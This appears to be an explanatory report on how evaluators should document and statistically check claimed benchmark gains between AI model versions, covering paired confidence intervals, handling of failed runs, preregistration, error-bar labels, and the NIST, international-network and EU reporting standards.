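ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends publishing as much as possible by default. Its minimum is the purpose of the test, the method, the model's specifications, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Checking a gain between two versions takes a more detailed list:

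| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, hosts and test dates | A developer can change the model behind a name, and hosts can serve the same model differently |
| Benchmark edition and subset | Corrected questions change scores, and a score "on MATH" may come from a subset of 500 problems |
| Excluded questions, with reasons | Leaving out questions that one version fails creates a gain |
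| Setup, including reasoning effort and safeguards | Otherwise nobody can tell the model's contribution from the setup's |
| Number of runs and how the tester combined them | An average, a best-of-five and a majority vote measure different things |
| Grader, with its version and instructions | A changed grader can raise scores without any change in the model |
| Failed runs and how they counted | Server errors can look like wrong answers |
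| Result of every run on every question | Readers can then pair the answers, cluster them and correct faulty questions |
| Interval method | Different methods give different intervals from the same data |
| Analysis choices fixed in advance | Choices made after seeing the data can favour the preferred result |
| Funding and other interests | Readers can judge where they most need an independent check |

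A model may not run with the settings the tester requested. Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. One host, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A report can help readers detect this kind of error by giving the average number of tokens per answer, which would normally rise with reasoning effort.

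A report must state how it treats failed runs, because several rules are defensible. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it tried each question up to three times and counted remaining errors as wrong answers. For its public benchmark results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. In the 200-question example, suppose that 5 percent of version 2's requests fail because its servers are overloaded during release week. Counting those failures as wrong answers lowers its score from 65 to about 62 percent, which hides more than 3 points of the 5-point gain.

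A report should also give the date of the benchmark, because correct answers can change. ISED gives the example of a test question asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. If the prime minister has changed since the answer key was written, a newer model can lose a point for giving the new name. If the key has been updated, the newer model can outscore its predecessor on that question without being more capable.

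Readers can sometimes spot an omission by checking a score against the numbers of questions and runs. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 164 right answers give 82.8 percent and 165 give 83.3 percent. A published score of 83.0 percent therefore can't come from one complete run. It could be an average over four runs, with 657 right answers out of 792, or the tester may have left out some questions.

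The method used to calculate a confidence interval can also visibly change the result. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, ISED gives a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, using Wilson's method. The usual formula gives 76 to 90 percent. Readers who don't know which method the tester used may think a correct interval is wrong.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep complete logs, including everything the model received and wrote and the reasoning of any AI grader. It also advises them to record the exact version of the test code and to tag every log as debugging, tuning or the final test. The tags let readers count the attempts that came before the published one. If a question turns out to be faulty, the logs also let someone regrade an old model version's answers, even when that version is no longer available.

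Testers can fix their choices in advance by preregistering, which means recording the plan before collecting any data. In the network's version, testers write and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model for testing. For a claimed gain, the plan should name the two versions, the main benchmark, the number of runs, how to treat failed runs, and the size of gain that would matter. Testers can still add analyses later if they label them as additions.

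A preregistered plan also shows how many questions are left for the final result. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark to tune the setup and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score, but says the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. If a tester reserved a quarter of the 200-question benchmark for the final score, that score would rest on only 50 questions. With five runs of each question, the minimum detectable gain would double from 5 to 10 points. A report that gave only the size of the whole benchmark would make the comparison look much more precise than it is.

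### A model sentence

With these items on record, one sentence can report the main result:

Version 2 gained 5.0 points over version 1 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 8.5; 200 questions, five runs each, paired, same setup).

The interval is for the gain itself, calculated from paired results. From the two scores alone, a reader could calculate only the unpaired interval, roughly −3 to +13 points, which wrongly suggests that the data can't show an improvement. Dividing the width of the paired interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, 1.8 points, which lets the reader test the gain against zero or any other value, or combine it with a later measurement.

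The sentence still doesn't specify which population the interval refers to. The interval above applies to questions of this kind in general, while the interval for these 200 questions alone is 2.4 to 7.6. Adding "for similar questions" or "for these questions" makes clear which is meant.

Publishing an interval for each score and letting readers check for overlap doesn't work as well. ISED suggests that two models with 83 and 87 right answers out of 100 may be statistically indistinguishable because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is correct for this example if each model had one run. Even if the better model correctly answered every question the other did, plus four more, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. But with 1,000 questions, the intervals for scores of 83 and 87 percent would still overlap slightly, although the gap would be significant even without pairing.

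A report about a safety threshold should give an upper bound on the model's score. Version 1 scored 60 percent, and the warning line is 65 percent. One run on 200 questions gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 65.7 percent, which is above the line, while five runs give 64.8 percent, which is just below it. So whether the developer has to add safeguards could depend on the number of runs. The developer can prevent a dispute by stating before the test which bound it will use and what happens if the bound crosses the line. The report should also describe the elicitation, because the bound covers only chance variation in the chosen setup.

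### What developers' error bars mean

Developers have begun to publish more error bars, but often without saying what the bars show. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives several recent examples. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. The data company Scale AI published averages with a plus-or-minus figure labelled only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Arawjo found only one report that used 95 percent intervals as error bars, METR's on time horizons. Arawjo, who develops statistical software for such tests, didn't survey reports systematically, so the examples don't show how common each practice is.

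A bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95 percent interval is about twice as wide. If a report gives "60 ± 3.5" without a label, the 95 percent interval could be 56.5 to 63.5 or 53 to 67. A tester who misread the label-free figure when planning a follow-up would use about four times too many questions or only a quarter of the number needed.

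Anthropic labels some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, "within problems" means that the calculation resamples the attempts at each problem but keeps the problems the same, so the bars would include only run noise. For version 1 in the 200-question example, with five runs, a standard error of this kind is 0.9 points, while a 95 percent interval that also allows for the choice of questions extends 5.7 points to each side. Both figures are legitimate, but the second is about six times the first, so readers need a label that specifies which one the chart shows.

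Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95 percent intervals, perhaps with shading that fades towards the 99 and 99.9 percent limits so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp cutoff. This improves charts of single scores, but a chart of progress between versions should plot the gain with its own interval.

### Reporting standards

NIST published its guidelines for automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the international network's first guide, which still cited that draft. Both documents are voluntary.

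Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft but asks for firmer rules. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would add the variation between runs to the per-question results that the draft suggests testers consider publishing. They also want NIST to treat the release of transcripts, which the draft calls an emerging practice, as a condition for any meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the models' most common rule violation, which the final scores would have hidden.

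The researchers base their case on their own study of 14 models, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Their reliability measure combines consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failures. They call these findings preliminary, and they are promoting their own measurement framework. Still, the result is a good reason to publish every run separately, since average accuracy can rise while the model becomes no more dependable.

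Always requiring five runs per question would sometimes waste money, because a tester with plenty of good questions does better running each one once. Repeating a random subset of the benchmark would be enough to measure consistency and to separate the noise between runs from the noise due to the choice of questions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. According to the network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its conclusion), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

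| Document | Force | Most useful for checking a gain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Covers statistical uncertainty, question-level results and qualified claims | Leaves repeated runs to the tester |
| Network guide | Voluntary | Asks for full logs, exact settings and uncertainty | Excludes the interpretation of results and much that is specific to agents |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, tied to binding law | Requires valid and reproducible evaluations | A test can be reproducible for a regulator without giving the public any data |

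The network does not say which practices a tester with little money should prioritize. Publishing question-level results is a strong candidate, because the results already exist when the test ends and releasing them costs almost nothing.

NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. A gain between versions would be the difference between two such improvements. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments until 22 February. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has also adopted in the name of its testing centre.

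### What independent reruns have found

On simple tests, scores from independent runs tend to match the developers' own. Epoch AI reports this for GPQA-Diamond, even though developers and outside testers use different prompts. On more complicated tests, differences in setup can produce a score far from the published one. For example, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified just from using its newer interface for sending requests.

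A rerun that agrees with the developer's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because testers often know that score before they start. Epoch AI describes independent testing as a laborious process of trying to match known scores through outside hosts. The network advises comparing early results with developers' scores and investigating large discrepancies. This can reveal a broken server, but a tester who looks for faults only when the score is too low, and stops once it matches, will tend to confirm the published figure whether or not it is right. The rerun is more informative if the tester publishes the score from before any repairs, along with each change that followed, and better still if the tester settles the setup on other questions or an older model.

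Even if each version's rerun score is within 2 points of its published score, the rerun gain can differ from the published gain by as much as 4 points.

Rerunning a test without its faulty questions sometimes changes the conclusion. The Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from the customer-service benchmark tau-bench and tested the agents again. Nearly all the agents now appeared better at predicting their own failures, because the faulty answer key had made correct, confident work look like overconfidence.

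### Obstacles to checking a gain

Once a developer withdraws the old version, nobody outside the company can rerun the comparison or repeat it with new questions. If the developer has published the old version's answers, outsiders can still regrade them and recompute the gain. A developer who expects to withdraw a model can first run it on a reserve of unused questions and store the results for later comparisons.

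Silent changes are harder to notice because the model's name stays the same. Testers can repeat a fixed set of questions at intervals, but a small set detects only large changes. With 200 questions like those in the example and five runs each time, the score has to change by nearly 4 points for testers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Using a dated model version that the developer promises not to alter takes less work and is more reliable, although it doesn't protect against changes at the host.

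Secret benchmark questions keep answers out of training data, but they also stop outsiders from finding faulty questions. Most of FrontierMath's errors, for example, went unnoticed until 2026.

ISED proposes publishing part of a benchmark and keeping the rest private. If a new version gains more on the public part than on the private one, memorisation is a likely cause. The private part has to be large for this to work. With 400 public and 100 private questions like those in the example, and five runs each, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the comparison reliably detects only inflation of about 8 points or more. ISED also notes that developers can generate new training material from the published questions, and concludes that only withholding a large share of the questions substantially reduces the risk.

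Some questions are too dangerous to publish. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with NIST's testing centre and ran about 30 leading models on it, the best of which scored roughly 67 percent. An outsider can calculate that this score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, but can't inspect the questions or compare two models question by question.

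A tester can avoid part of this obstacle by replacing each dangerous question with a number and publishing only whether each version answered it correctly, with a label for groups of related questions. Readers can then recompute a paired interval without seeing any chemistry. ISED also suggests describing how the makers built and validated the questions, and perhaps adding invented examples. It distinguishes what the public should see from what governments and other trusted evaluators can see, and both from the detailed findings developers need to fix a weakness.

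Even when everything needed for a rerun is available, cost limits how much outsiders can repeat, and a less expensive partial rerun can find only large errors. An outsider who repeats 50 of the 200 questions, with five runs per version, and compares the results with the published ones for the same 50 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a discrepancy of about 10.5 points. Repeating all 200 lowers that threshold to about 5 points. Without the original question-level results, the outsider would have to compare results on the 50 questions with the published average for all 200, which is even less precise.

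### Outside evaluators and hidden test data

Evaluators with private access can avoid several of these obstacles. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that NIST's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre can test models before and after release, and can do some of this work in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide a dangerous ability.

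A third-party evaluator with secret questions can give them to both the old and new versions in the same setup, which few outsiders can do. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the evaluator is independent and free to publish unwelcome results. The report must still give an uncertainty interval for the gain and describe the setup.

Sending secret questions to a developer's servers also gives the developer a chance to see them. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or use them, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies. Edwards says the centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

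NIST launched a more open scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, on 27 July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that developers can voluntarily submit models for testing on data the developers have never had access to. Researchers can also contribute datasets and receive measurements of how leading models perform on them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers learn how their models compare with others under the same metrics, and NIST says that nobody will use the test data for training.

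The program can't yet check most of the gains that developers announce. It starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and the first of its four phases admits only a few outside models. PYMNTS reports that NIST warns against using results on so few datasets to predict general performance. Hiding the data also doesn't prevent selective reporting, so the published results need to include the number of variants each developer submitted.
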